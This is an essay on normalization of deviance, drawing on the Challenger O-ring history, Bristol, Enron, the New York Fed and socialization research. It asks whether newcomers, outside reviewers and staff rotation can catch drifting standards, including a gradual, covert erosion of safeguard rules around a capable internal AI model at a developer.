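# Newcomers, outside reviewers and rotation as checks on drifting standards at AI developers

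## How an organization comes to accept what it once refused

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as acceptable because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named it in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of why NASA kept launching the space shuttle with a rocket seal that some of its engineers had called unacceptable. A common remedy is to bring in people who have not lived through the process, such as new staff, outside reviewers, employees on rotation or board observers. Companies that build advanced AI can use the same remedy, which could also help their staff recognize a covert power grab, meaning a hidden attempt by the company's leaders to gain control that staff, the board or the public have not agreed to. How much such people can do depends on how the process works, and NASA's case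 is unusually well documented.

### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with fuel. At each joint between cases, two rubber O-rings, one a backup for the other, kept the burning gas inside. The contractor Morton Thiokol designed the joint under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage to them.

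In a 1977 pressure test, before any shuttle had flown, the joint opened where Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Over the next fifteen months he drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent up the chain. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

Gas first eroded a primary ring in flight on the second mission, in November 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised it at the reviews before the next launch. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. NASA's requirements prohibited such parts, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

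After a February 1984 flight returned with two damaged rings, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held. Relying on that 0.005-inch margin, NASA's top-level review cleared the next flight and accepted the possibility of some erosion, which the designers had ruled out.

The following January a shuttle flew with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch until then, and soot got past the primary rings. Thiokol told Marshall that the next flight could behave the same way and that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". By the time the 18-page briefing reached headquarters, it had become a single chart that left out temperature.

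Then, in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and began to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, NASA's formal bar on flying with an unresolved problem. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Mulloy blamed the failure on a leak test run at too low a pressure, and Marshall raised the pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let gas through. Nozzle rings had been damaged on 12 percent of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56 percent at the next and 88 percent at the highest. Five days before the accident, staff at Marshall marked the problem closed in their tracking system. Mulloy called the entry an error. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had proposed closing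 it, told the Commission that he had done so because he was asked to.

### Baseline and drift

A person's baseline is the standard they use to judge whether a practice is normal. A group drifts when its baseline gradually moves away from its original or written standard.

Mulloy testified that the reviews asked whether the latest damage lay within the program's experience base. In simplified form, reviewers compared the damage on the latest flight with the worst they had already accepted, found the difference small or explicable, and accepted the new damage, which then became part of the experience base. The designers' standard was zero damage, but after enough rounds the accepted damage could be far from zero without ever having been far from the previous worst. Officials also relied on calculations and tests, but the limits drawn from these moved as well. The depth of damage at which they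 said a ring would still seal rose from 0.095 inches to 0.125. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared the experience base to an elastic waistband.

This is why insiders cannot correct drift by looking harder. They would measure *x* and compare it with *b* more exactly, but the error is in *b*, and the comparison does not reveal it.

The pattern of evidence made matters worse, as Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents. Clean flights often followed damaged ones, so engineers believed their latest fix had worked. Some incidents had causes so rare, such as record cold, that nobody expected them again. Others became so frequent that the shuttle seemed to be performing as predicted. The first decision to fly also became a precedent, and people who had defended it in front of colleagues found it harder to reverse.

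Going back to the written rule is a limited check, because people can keep its words and change what they mean by them. The physicist Richard Feynman gives an example in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials claimed a "safety factor" of three for the O-rings because erosion had gone only a third as deep as it would have to go to make a ring fail. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not fallen, because the engineers designed the beam not to crack.

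He found the same thing in the shuttle's main engines, which different people looked after. The rule, borrowed from civil aviation, was to certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, officials made 1,375 seconds the limit, which eliminated the factor of two. They then argued that a crack was a maintenance matter and that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

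### What the Commission's outsiders saw, and what they missed

The commissioners had not sat through any of these reviews. One of them, Hotz, asked Mulloy whether erosion had been a bad sign when it first appeared, and whether the criteria for flying had gone up as the experience of erosion went up. Mulloy agreed to both. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why the ring that lost 0.171 inches had not discredited the analysis for the other joints. Ride worked for NASA and was an outsider only to the booster group, which suggests that people whose standards have not drifted can sometimes be found elsewhere in the same organization.

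The Commission also redid a comparison that managers had made the night before the launch. The managers had looked at joint temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above and on all four at 63 degrees or below. The joint temperature for Challenger's launch was 31 degrees.

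All this came after the accident, when the commissioners knew which of the shuttle's many anomalies mattered. Feynman likened the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff, deciding one flight at a time, did not see the launches that way. The objection is fair, but it is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, since she largely wrote the chapter in which it appears, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

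Vaughan went to the National Archives expecting to find that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules. Instead, she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that the commissioners had not understood the language the managers used and had therefore misread how they made decisions. Outside reviewers can be surprised because standards have drifted or because they don't understand the organization, and they may be unable to tell which. Anyone who sets up a review has to allow for both possibilities.

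If the managers who approved the Challenger launch knew they were gambling, the remedy is to replace them. But if their sense of what was normal had shifted, as Vaughan argues, successors from the same group will judge as they did. NASA transferred or retired the managers it held responsible, and seventeen years later it lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam insulation struck the wing. Foam had been coming off for years, and each time reviewers had found a reason to keep flying. That fits Vaughan's account better but doesn't prove it, because the budget and schedule pressures of the 1980s had also returned.

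Drift cannot explain everything about Challenger, because some insiders kept the older standard throughout. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in July 1985 that they could lose a flight and its crew, and Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their own managers had given in. The Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of that opposition or of the joint's recent problems. Columbia is closer to a pure case of drift, since the Board found no comparable record of rising concern about the foam in the years before the accident.

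### From noticing to action

A reset is a judgment, made by someone whose standards have not drifted, that leads the group to reconsider a practice. Someone must notice the practice, judge it to be wrong and say so, and others must act on the objection. Each of these four steps failed at least once in the O-ring history.

Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said after the accident that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 had he known that the second ring was no longer a dependable backup. Allowing for hindsight, his standards may have been sound, but he never saw the practice that violated them. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver, did see it, but thought the boosters were among the least worrying parts of the shuttle. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal. When the Commission asked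 whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In February 1979 Ray had taken the joint data to a company that made O-rings, whose staff told him that the ring was doing a job beyond its intended design and that NASA should consider another type of seal. They were in effect outside reviewers, and Ray put their opinion in writing, but NASA kept the design.

The check works only if all four steps succeed. If each had an independent 70% chance of success, all four would succeed about a quarter of the time. A company that hires observant reviewers but makes nobody responsible for answering them raises the first step's chance of success but leaves the last step's near zero.

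Feynman found one part of the shuttle program where the standard had held, the flight software. A separate group tested every release as if it were a hostile customer, and the developers treated any error it found as serious and traced its origin. It had found only about six in all. The contrast is suggestive because the software people worked in the same agency on the same launches. But it rests on one man's judgment from a short inquiry, and software is easier to check. A program can fail in a test without hurting anyone, whereas engineers could examine the rings only after the boosters came back. Even for the software, managers had recently proposed cutting the testing, arguing that it was no longer necessary so late in the program.

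A newcomer, someone recently hired or transferred in, could provide the different baseline, since they bring a standard from elsewhere and see the daily work. Vaughan is not optimistic about newcomers, though. Some adopt a practice without questioning it. Others object at first, but then hear the reasoning behind the earlier decisions, learn that this is how the group does things, and take part. The sooner newcomers accept the practice, the less time they are useful as a check.

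Visiting reviewers do not depend on the group in the same way, but they may see very little. Vaughan says NASA's external safety panel was handicapped because it inspected so infrequently. Problems also reached safety staff only if the engineers had already classed them as serious. After Columbia, NASA hired a firm to survey its culture, but Vaughan doubted the method because surveys rely on insiders, who can be blind to parts of their own culture, and only 40 percent had replied. She would add outside observers who become temporary members and stay long enough to sit in meetings, read documents and hear casual talk. These observers are exposed to the same pull as any new employee, which is the argument for rotation, or replacing them after a fixed term.

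At an AI developer, drift could let a covert power grab proceed in steps too small to alarm anyone. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any use of its most capable internal model without safeguards, and logs each use. An executive asks for an exception for an urgent project, and nothing bad follows. The next request cites the first. Some months later, a few people around the executive use the model this way with neither approval nor a log, and staff who remember the rule think it applies only to ordinary projects. In some respects this would be harder to catch than O-ring erosion. Nobody at NASA wanted the rings to burn, whereas a leader who wants the rule gone can choose the size and timing of every exception. Engineers could also measure the erosion after each flight, but unlogged use may leave no trace. If an employee objects, the person with the authority to act on the complaint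 may be the one who asked for the exception.

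## Whether newcomers and visitors notice what insiders miss

The case for bringing in newcomers assumes that they see things insiders miss. Studies in control rooms, cockpits and hospitals have mostly examined a narrower claim, that a mistake is more likely to be noticed when someone other than the person who made it looks at it. The evidence for this is fairly good, but it applies only partly to practices that a whole group has come to accept.

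### Who catches a mistake

People who diagnose a problem early sometimes keep to the diagnosis as contrary evidence comes in. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, calls this a fixation. The first diagnosis is usually reasonable given what anyone could know at the time, but people then discount or reinterpret signs that the situation has changed. The operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted in 1979, seem to have done this. Woods and Cook conclude, from research on nuclear plant operators by Woods and several colleagues, that a team usually escapes a fixation only when somebody comes to the situation fresh.

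Woods and Cook give no figures for that conclusion, and a newcomer often brings new information too, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from being new. They also suggest two remedies that need no newcomer. A team can assign one member to criticize everyone else's assessment, or engineers can redesign the displays so that operators see more clearly whether their actions are working.

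Experiments on how people catch their own errors help explain why a second person matters. Alexander's 1998 master's thesis, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reviews several. In one, from 1984, Allwood asked sixteen people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They caught 87 percent of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52 percent of their errors in choosing one. Someone who follows the wrong method perfectly will find no errors when checking their work against the plan.

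The gap between how often people miss their reasoning mistakes and how often they miss their slips and lapses can be narrower. Rizzo and colleagues had sixteen people search a database under two sets of conditions. Under one set, they missed 32 percent of their mistakes in reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 5 percent of their slips and lapses. Under the other, they missed 18 percent and 16 percent, respectively.

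Both experiments took place in laboratories, on simple tasks that people did at their own pace. Alexander looked at incidents that pilots and others had reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American database. Most of the errors in her sample were lapses, in which a pilot failed to do something required, or mistakes, in which the pilot meant to do the wrong thing. In most of these cases an air traffic controller had to intervene. Slips, in which a pilot meant to do the right thing but did it badly, rarely appeared in the reports. Alexander thinks pilots usually corrected those before they became worth reporting. Because controllers had their own instruments and their own picture of the traffic, her result supports having a second observer with separate information, but it provides little evidence about whether that observer should be new.

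The most lopsided result in her review comes from a hospital where, in 1962, Barker placed an observer with nine nurses as they gave out medicines. The observer recorded 93 errors, eight of them by one nurse, and the nurses noticed none. Barker estimated that the hospital's staff made about 51,000 such errors in a year when they filed 36 reports.

The observer compared each dose with the doctor's original order and so could catch errors the nurses missed. The nurses updated patient records from medication cards, and their routine did not require them to check the original order. Anyone who checked only against the card would miss an error on the card itself, much as the damage to NASA's O-rings looked normal to anyone who compared it with the previous flight.

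The records people keep of their own errors understate how much they need others to catch them, because people can't record errors that nobody discovers. When Sellen asked 75 people in 1990 to report every error they made during the day and how they had found it, another person had intervened in only 15.6 percent of cases. Barker's nurses might have reported no errors if they had kept the same record.

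### What the person arriving does not know

Operating rooms offer a closer test, because one anesthesiologist often replaces another mid-operation. In 1982, when hospitals expected anesthesiologists to stay for the whole operation, Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues published a study of incidents connected with these exchanges. Cooper and Kamdar (2010) look back on the study in *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*. They write that the person taking over sometimes spotted a problem that the person leaving had missed. They also list errors that followed from poor handovers, including wrong drugs or doses and a change to a technique that was unsafe for the patient.

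Whether staff exchanges reveal more problems than they cause seems to depend on the hospital. Researchers who interviewed anesthesiologists at two hospitals in the 1970s found that the balance differed strikingly between the two. At one, exchanges caused as many incidents as they brought to light. The researchers suspected that the hospitals handed over responsibility for patients differently. Their figures came from what people remembered and chose to mention, so they show relative frequency at best.

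Cooper and Kamdar describe a case in which someone new to a patient did harm. A man had a tube in his spine to drain fluid after surgery. When an anesthesiologist tried to pull it out, it stretched. A neurosurgeon advised removing it the next day under general anesthesia, and all five anesthesiologists on duty the next morning knew the plan. The removal slipped to the end of the day, when a colleague arriving for the night shift offered to do it. The head anesthesiologist knew she had experience with such drains and agreed without telling her anything more. She did not read the chart, and she pulled on the tube while the man was awake. It broke, leaving a piece in his spinal canal that the neurosurgeon had to remove by surgery. The man suffered no major consequences.

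Doctors do not usually remove these drains in an operating room, so the entry on the schedule was a sign that something was unusual. As an experienced newcomer, she was well placed to find it odd, but she took it as routine. Even if she had found it odd, she would still have had to ask why, because a newcomer cannot tell just by looking whether a strange arrangement has a good reason behind it.

HospiMedica's *Anesthesiologist Handoffs Affect Post-Surgical Outcomes* reports a later cohort study, which Jones and colleagues published in JAMA in 2018. The researchers compared patients whose anesthesiologist handed over completely to another with patients who had no handover. Before adjustment, 44 percent of patients with a handover died, returned to the hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29 percent of those without. After adjustment, handovers were still associated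 with more deaths and major complications, but not with more readmissions.

Two other studies found the same pattern. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* reports that each handover raised the risk of death or serious illness in the hospital by 8 percent. The increase was similar for senior anesthesiologists, trainees and nurse anesthetists. ECRI (2016), an American patient safety organization, summarizes a study of 927 patients who had planned bowel surgery at one hospital between 2006 and 2010. Of these patients, 57 percent had one anesthesiologist throughout, 31 percent had two, and 12 percent had three or more. Patients with more anesthesiologists had higher odds of a complication afterwards.

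None of this proves that handovers harm patients. An operation that runs long or goes badly is more likely to outlast somebody's shift, so patients with handovers may have been worse off before the handover. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers have measured. In the bowel surgery study, only one patient had an adverse event during the operation, which makes it even harder to trace the later complications to a handover.

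The outcome figures also measure something different from what Cooper asked about. They give the net result for patients, so they don't show when a relieving anesthesiologist catches one problem and causes another. In a handover, the person who knows the patient also leaves. A company that adds an outside reviewer gains a second view and keeps everyone who understands the work. A company that rotates its staff also gains a new view, but it can lose the person who knows why an odd arrangement exists.

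### Errors and accepted practices

Nearly all of this research concerns errors, meaning things people did not intend. Alexander excluded deliberate departures from safe procedure, which she calls violations, from her study because people who commit them do not need help detecting them. But a practice that a group has normalized begins as a deliberate departure. NASA's managers knew that gas was eroding the O-rings and had charts showing how deep the erosion was.

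When someone points out an error, the argument is usually short. Woods and Cook observe that once a fixated team has heard the correct diagnosis, it seems obvious even to them. The newcomer and the team share a standard, and the newcomer has only applied it to a fact the team overlooked. With a normalized practice, both sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the practice is acceptable. The group has reasons for it, often documented at length, that the newcomer usually hasn't read.

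To notice a normalized practice, a newcomer therefore needs a different standard, from the written rule or from another workplace, and has to trust it over what everyone nearby accepts. Newcomers without one may take the conditions they find on arrival as normal. It can also be hard to tell whether someone missed a deviation or saw it and accepted it. Barker counted doses given half an hour early or late as errors, and a nurse who seemed to miss such an error may have thought half an hour was close enough.

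A new engineer at the AI developer whose executive kept obtaining exceptions might notice that the log has no entry for the executive's team. If she takes this for a fault in the logging software, she will report it, and somebody will thank her. If she asks and learns that the team has a standing exception, she has to judge whether a company should allow that practice. A record of faults that newcomers have reported would show that they notice faults, but it would be poor evidence that they would object to a practice like the standing exception.

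### Bristol

Stephen Bolsin is the best-known example of a newcomer who objected to a practice rather than an error. He became an anesthesiologist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988, after working at the Brompton, a specialist heart hospital in London. Heart operations on babies took longer in Bristol than he was used to, and more of the babies died.

Bolsin's colleagues knew about the deaths, but the surgeons had explanations for them: they did few of these operations, some of the children were very sick, and a surgeon's results with a new procedure improve with practice. Each explanation was plausible, and together they could account for almost any number of deaths for several years. The surgeons judged Bristol by what they expected of it, but Bolsin compared it with the Brompton, where he had watched other surgeons do the same work in less time.

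Bolsin wrote to the hospital's chief executive in 1990, without success. He and a colleague then collected figures on the operations and compared them with national results, so that other people could check his concerns. In January 1995 the hospital scheduled an operation on an 18-month-old boy, Joshua Loveday. Bolsin argued against it at a meeting the evening before, but the surgeon went ahead, and the boy died. The hospital asked two outside specialists to review the unit only after his death.

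In 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found two surgeons and the chief executive guilty of serious professional misconduct. A public inquiry later concluded that more babies had died at Bristol than at comparable hospitals. Bolsin had seen the problem early, but more than four years passed between his letter and the outside review. A better newcomer would not have shortened that delay, because Bristol lacked anyone with the authority and the will to act on what he said.

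### Enron

Sherron Watkins, an accountant, had worked for years at Enron, the Texas energy company, when she moved to a new job under Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, in the summer of 2001. He asked her to look for assets that the company could sell. Going through the list, she found that Enron was not reporting losses on some of its investments because certain outside entities had agreed to cover them. Those entities mainly owned Enron's own stock, so they could pay only while the share price held up, and it was falling.

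Watkins could spot the problem using ordinary accounting, without comparing Enron to another company, because a company cannot insure itself against losses with its own shares. Her new job mattered because it put the list in front of her. Like Sally Ride on the Challenger commission, she came from outside the group but within the organization, so she could read the documents without weeks of explanation.

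In August 2001, just after Enron's chief executive resigned, Sherron Watkins wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, warning that accounting scandals could bring the company down. She advised him not to give the matter to Enron's usual law firm, because it had worked on some of the deals. Lay met her and then hired that firm to investigate. The lawyers agreed not to reexamine the accounting and reported that no wider investigation was necessary. Enron went bankrupt in December.

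Some insiders had also seen the trouble. Vincent Kaminski, who ran the company's research group, had objected two years earlier to one of the first deals of this type. His training in finance gave him a standard that the dealmakers did not share. Unlike at Bristol and NASA, some of the people involved at Enron were concealing what they did, and Fastow later pleaded guilty to fraud. If leaders hide a practice, a newcomer's standards are useful only once a transfer, an audit or an accident lets the newcomer see it. Staff at an AI developer would face the same difficulty with a covert power grab.

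### The New York Fed

Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the autumn of 2011, after years in banks' legal and compliance departments. The New York Fed stations examiners inside the largest financial firms, and it assigned her to the team at Goldman Sachs. She asked Goldman for its policy on conflicts of interest and concluded that it had no firm-wide policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance.

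Senior colleagues disagreed with her, and one pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, about seven months after she started. She sued, saying she was fired because of the finding. The New York Fed denied this and said it fired her over her performance. A judge dismissed the suit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. That autumn, journalists broadcast recordings she had secretly made at work, in which some of her colleagues sounded reluctant to press the bank.

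Segarra was new to a team of reviewers, which makes her case the closest of the three to the arrangements that AI developers are considering. She compared what she found with written guidance and with what she had seen at other banks. Her colleagues knew Goldman better and may have learned which demands were worth making, or they may have absorbed the view of the firm they were examining. Later events did not settle which was true, because Goldman did not collapse and no inquiry re-examined the same questions in hindsight.

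A disagreement between a newcomer and a group shows that their standards differ, but not which of them has gone wrong. Woods and Cook retell how the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers differed widely because the method required them to combine what they heard from a clock with what they saw through a telescope. Maskelyne had blamed Kinnebrook for the disagreement, and firing him left the method as unreliable as before.

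### The newcomers nobody wrote about

Bolsin, Watkins and Segarra are well known because they objected. Other doctors, accountants and examiners joined those groups in the same years, and most left no record of noticing a problem. Some may have noticed one and kept quiet, as people in new jobs have good reason to, and others may have noticed nothing. Some may have objected and then accepted an explanation that seemed good, rightly or wrongly. Anyone who reads only the famous cases would think that newcomers reliably see what is wrong.

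Someone designing a check needs to compare the proportion of newcomers who notice a problem with the proportion of insiders who do, and cases cannot supply either figure. Suppose a department has 200 long-serving staff and 10 recent arrivals, and two insiders and one newcomer object to a practice. The file will show twice as many insiders as newcomers, although newcomers objected at ten times the rate. In a department with high turnover, where 150 of the 200 people are recent arrivals, three newcomers and one insider might object. The file would then show three times as many newcomers as insiders, but both groups objected at the same rate of 2 percent.

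A second gap is that nobody holds an inquiry when a newcomer objects to a practice that turns out to be sound. Even if only one in twenty objections from new staff concerned a real problem, a reviewer could collect many cases in which the newcomer was right.

Knowing how a story ended also changes how people judge it. Woods and Cook describe an experiment in which Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anesthesiologists descriptions of patient care that were identical except for the outcome. The anesthesiologists consistently rated the care substandard when the patient had done badly and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Other experimenters found that warning people about this bias did not remove it. Readers of the Bristol and Enron cases know that children died and the company went bankrupt, so the warnings look clearer, and the people who dismissed them more foolish, than they could have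 at the time. Segarra's case is useful partly because no such disaster followed.

Individual cases can show that a newcomer is able to notice a practice that a group has accepted, and what the newcomer compared it with, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires asking every newcomer and recording the answers of those who noticed nothing as well. Inspection agencies come closer to this than companies do, because they keep records of visits on which inspectors found no fault. Researchers can use those records to test whether inspectors find more on a first visit than on later ones.

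## How quickly newcomers adapt, and how much turnover moves a norm

Inspection records can also show the adaptation window, which is the time a newcomer takes to start judging as insiders do. If the window lasts a year, a company can let new staff settle in before asking them what looks odd, but if it lasts a few weeks, most companies will ask too late. The window also affects whether a steady flow of new people can pull a whole group back toward its original standard or whether the group absorbs them without changing.

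### Inspectors who changed garages

In much of the United States, drivers must have their cars' exhaust tested, often at private garages. Garages have reason to be lenient, because drivers tend to return to one that has passed them before. A skilled mechanic can get almost any car to pass by making temporary adjustments or testing a cleaner car in its place. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, obtained the records of more than three million tests from the urban areas of one northern state in 2003 and 2004.

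Each inspector had an identification number, so Pierce and Snyder could follow the 1,104 who worked at more than one garage. They estimated how readily an inspector's colleagues at each garage passed cars, adjusting for factors such as a car's age, mileage and make. They then compared each inspector's own pass rates at different garages, so an inspector's general tendency to be strict or lenient could not explain the result.

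When inspectors changed garages, their pass rates shifted partway toward those of the new garage. An inspector who moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 percent higher typically raised their own rate by 1.78 percent, a little under a fifth of the difference. Other versions of the analysis gave increases of between 1 and 2 percent.

Pierce and Snyder then tested whether a garage had less influence on inspectors in their first month there than at other times. They found no significant difference, with this cut-off or others, and concluded that inspectors adjusted almost immediately. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and they are cautious about the result, partly because they could not see when inspectors had started the jobs they already held in January 2003. But the estimate is precise enough that a first-month influence below about three-quarters of the later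 level is unlikely, so if inspectors adapted gradually, they did most of it within weeks.

In the same analysis, however, inspectors passed about half a percentage point fewer cars in their first month at an average garage than at other times. Only about 7 percent of cars failed, so they were noticeably stricter in that month. New arrivals may have been holding on to a stricter standard, or they may not yet have learned which adjustments the garage used.

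The pull was more than three times as strong at garages that ran over 1,000 tests in the two years as at smaller ones. Inspectors who had personally done more than 1,000 tests responded only about a quarter as much as the rest. A company that wants newcomers to keep their standards might therefore look for people who have done a great deal of the same work elsewhere. This is a guess, because a count of tests over two years is a poor measure of experience, and Pierce and Snyder do not know why the busy inspectors responded less.

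The study is also cautious about causal claims because inspectors chose when and where to move. Colleagues, a manager's instructions or financial incentives might have influenced a new inspector, and the records cannot separate these. Garages averaged fewer than two inspectors on a given day, so an "organization" could mean a single colleague.

### Behaving like an insider and judging like one

An inspector who passes a car that should fail its emissions test in her first week may know that it is fraud. Pierce and Snyder think the speed of the change means that employers were influencing inspectors' behavior more than their beliefs about what was right. Beliefs matter more to a company that wants to use newcomers as a check, because a newcomer who has adopted a practice is still useful if she would call it wrong when asked. Inspectors may well keep recognizing fraud after they start committing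 it, but test records don't include their opinions, so they can't show for how long.

*Normalization* (2025), by the management scholar Blake Ashforth, describes how organizations change recruits' judgment so that they will dispose of bombs, slaughter animals or work in polar research stations. The organizations choose promising people and place them in what Ashforth calls a social cocoon, where everyone around them shares strong expectations. Through ordinary talk, colleagues teach recruits a way of seeing the work and an ideology to go with it. The organization plays down some parts of a recruit's old identity and affirms others. It also mixes gradual exposure with full immersion, makes the work routine and helps people cope with the stress, and all these practices strengthen one another.

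Ashforth argues that newcomers adapt in largely the same way whether the group's goal is admirable or extremist. A company therefore cannot judge whether its norms are good by how smoothly its staff settle in. An AI developer that forbids staff to discuss their work outside, and hires people who already share its aims, has partly closed them off from other views before any leader has thought of misusing that isolation. With gradual exposure, a newcomer may also go through in a few weeks the steps that took the group several years.

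Ashforth explains how people come to see the extraordinary as ordinary, but does not say how many weeks this takes. The large body of research on how new employees settle in is a likely place to look. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 256 studies and combines the results of 183. Socialization is the usual term for the process by which a newcomer learns and adopts a group's norms. The paper uses four signs that a newcomer has adjusted, which are feeling accepted by colleagues, understanding the role, feeling able to do the tasks, and feeling a good fit with the organization.

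Length of service had at most a modest relationship with these signs. This doesn't show that newcomers adjust almost at once, because the people in such studies are nearly all recent arrivals, and their length of service may vary too little to reveal an effect. A correlation between settling in and, say, having a supportive mentor also can't be used to estimate how many months settling in takes. Nor do the four signs measure whether newcomers have adopted the company's standards, which matters for a check on drift. An employee can feel accepted and competent while thinking that the company's approval process is seriously wrong.

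The review found that newcomers adjusted better when experienced colleagues acted as role models and the organization affirmed who they were. The correlations were 0.29 to 0.47, which is large for this kind of research. Newcomers who felt accepted were also more satisfied and performed better. Feeling accepted probably also makes people readier to accept local practices, though these studies did not measure that. If it does, a good induction program shortens the time newcomers take to adapt, and few companies would give up the program to prevent this.

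Bauer and colleagues also describe a 2017 study in which van der Werff and Buckley tracked newcomers' trust in their colleagues. Newcomers' willingness to rely on the group and to discuss their feelings honestly grew in bursts followed by plateaus. A new employee probably notices most in the early weeks, when she is least ready to tell the people around her, and she may have less to say by the time she trusts them enough to be frank.

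Some newcomers also leave before anyone asks what they think of the company's practices. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a third of new hires quit within their first year, and newcomers who feel they fit poorly are somewhat more likely to leave. A company that interviews staff after twelve months will hear only from those who stayed, and they will seem comfortable with its practices partly because others have left.

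The evidence on conduct therefore suggests that newcomers adapt in less than a month, but there is no comparable evidence on how quickly their judgment changes. Someone planning a check should assume that it changes early too, since asking newcomers too soon does little harm and asking too late may miss their original view.

### A false norm that outlived its authors

Even if every newcomer adapts, a group's norms might still shift as members are replaced, because each newcomer may adapt slightly less than completely. Psychologists have tested this with an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move to someone staring at it. Because there is no real movement to measure, people rely on each other's estimates of how far the light moved.

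In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell used the autokinetic illusion, in which a stationary light seems to move, to test how long a false norm survives after the people who started it have gone. MacNeil and Sherif describe the experiment in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. Left to themselves, people reported about 4 inches of movement. In the experimental groups, one to three members were plants who secretly worked for the experimenters and announced estimates of 15 to 16 inches. After each round, the experimenters replaced one plant with a new subject who knew nothing of the arrangement. Once all the plants were gone, they kept replacing the longest-serving member in the same way.

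The false norm fell sharply toward 4 inches in every version, and the number of plants made little clear difference. But the norm lasted for several replacements after the last plant left, so people who had been deceived passed the deception on. Jacobs and Campbell thought it faded because each new member gave estimates a little lower than those of the people they learned from, and the next newcomer then learned from the lower figure. As in the O-ring case, each step starts from the last accepted value, but here the steps move toward what an unprejudiced person would see.

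MacNeil and Sherif suspected that this norm had collapsed quickly because it was so implausible. It spanned only one inch and was far from anything people would have said unprompted. They ran their own version with groups of four high school boys and a range of seven inches. The plants' estimates centered on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. Groups with no plants settled at a little under 5 inches.

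The 18-inch norm faded faster than the 12-inch norm. In the fourth session without a plant, only 5 percent of estimates in the 18-inch groups still fell within the range that the plants had used, compared with 72 percent in the 12-inch groups. If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the room by that session had ever sat with a plant. Four sessions later, estimates in the 12-inch groups were still about 35 percent of the way from the natural norm to the planted one, compared with about 13 percent in the 18-inch groups.

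MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, so the percentages are rough. The boys also had no stake in the answer, and MacNeil and Sherif point out that attitudes people care about, such as political and religious ones, can last for generations after they have stopped making sense. Still, the comparison is discouraging for anyone relying on turnover to correct drift, because the moderate departure was the one that lasted, and a group that drifts in small steps tends to arrive at practices that seem only moderately odd.

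The norm could fade because each new boy could look at the light himself, which gave him evidence independent of the group. A new employee often has no such evidence. If her colleagues tell her that one executive's team has a standing exception to a rule, she has no similar way to check how many exceptions a company should allow.

In a 1971 follow-up experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, groups dropped difficult norms as their members were replaced but kept easy ones. Each group had three people and a target number. Without talking, each member had to choose a number from 0 to 10 so that the three numbers added up to the target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters taught some groups an easy one and others a difficult one, then replaced the members one at a time for eleven generations. By the fourth generation, the groups with difficult procedures had switched to easier ones.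 The groups with easy procedures kept them to the end, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

So turnover moved groups toward whatever was convenient for their current members. Skipping a safeguard is usually the convenient option. At the AI developer in the earlier example, using the executive's exception is easier than following the two-person approval rule. If staff behave as Weick and Gilfillan's subjects did, turnover would gradually replace the rule with the exception.

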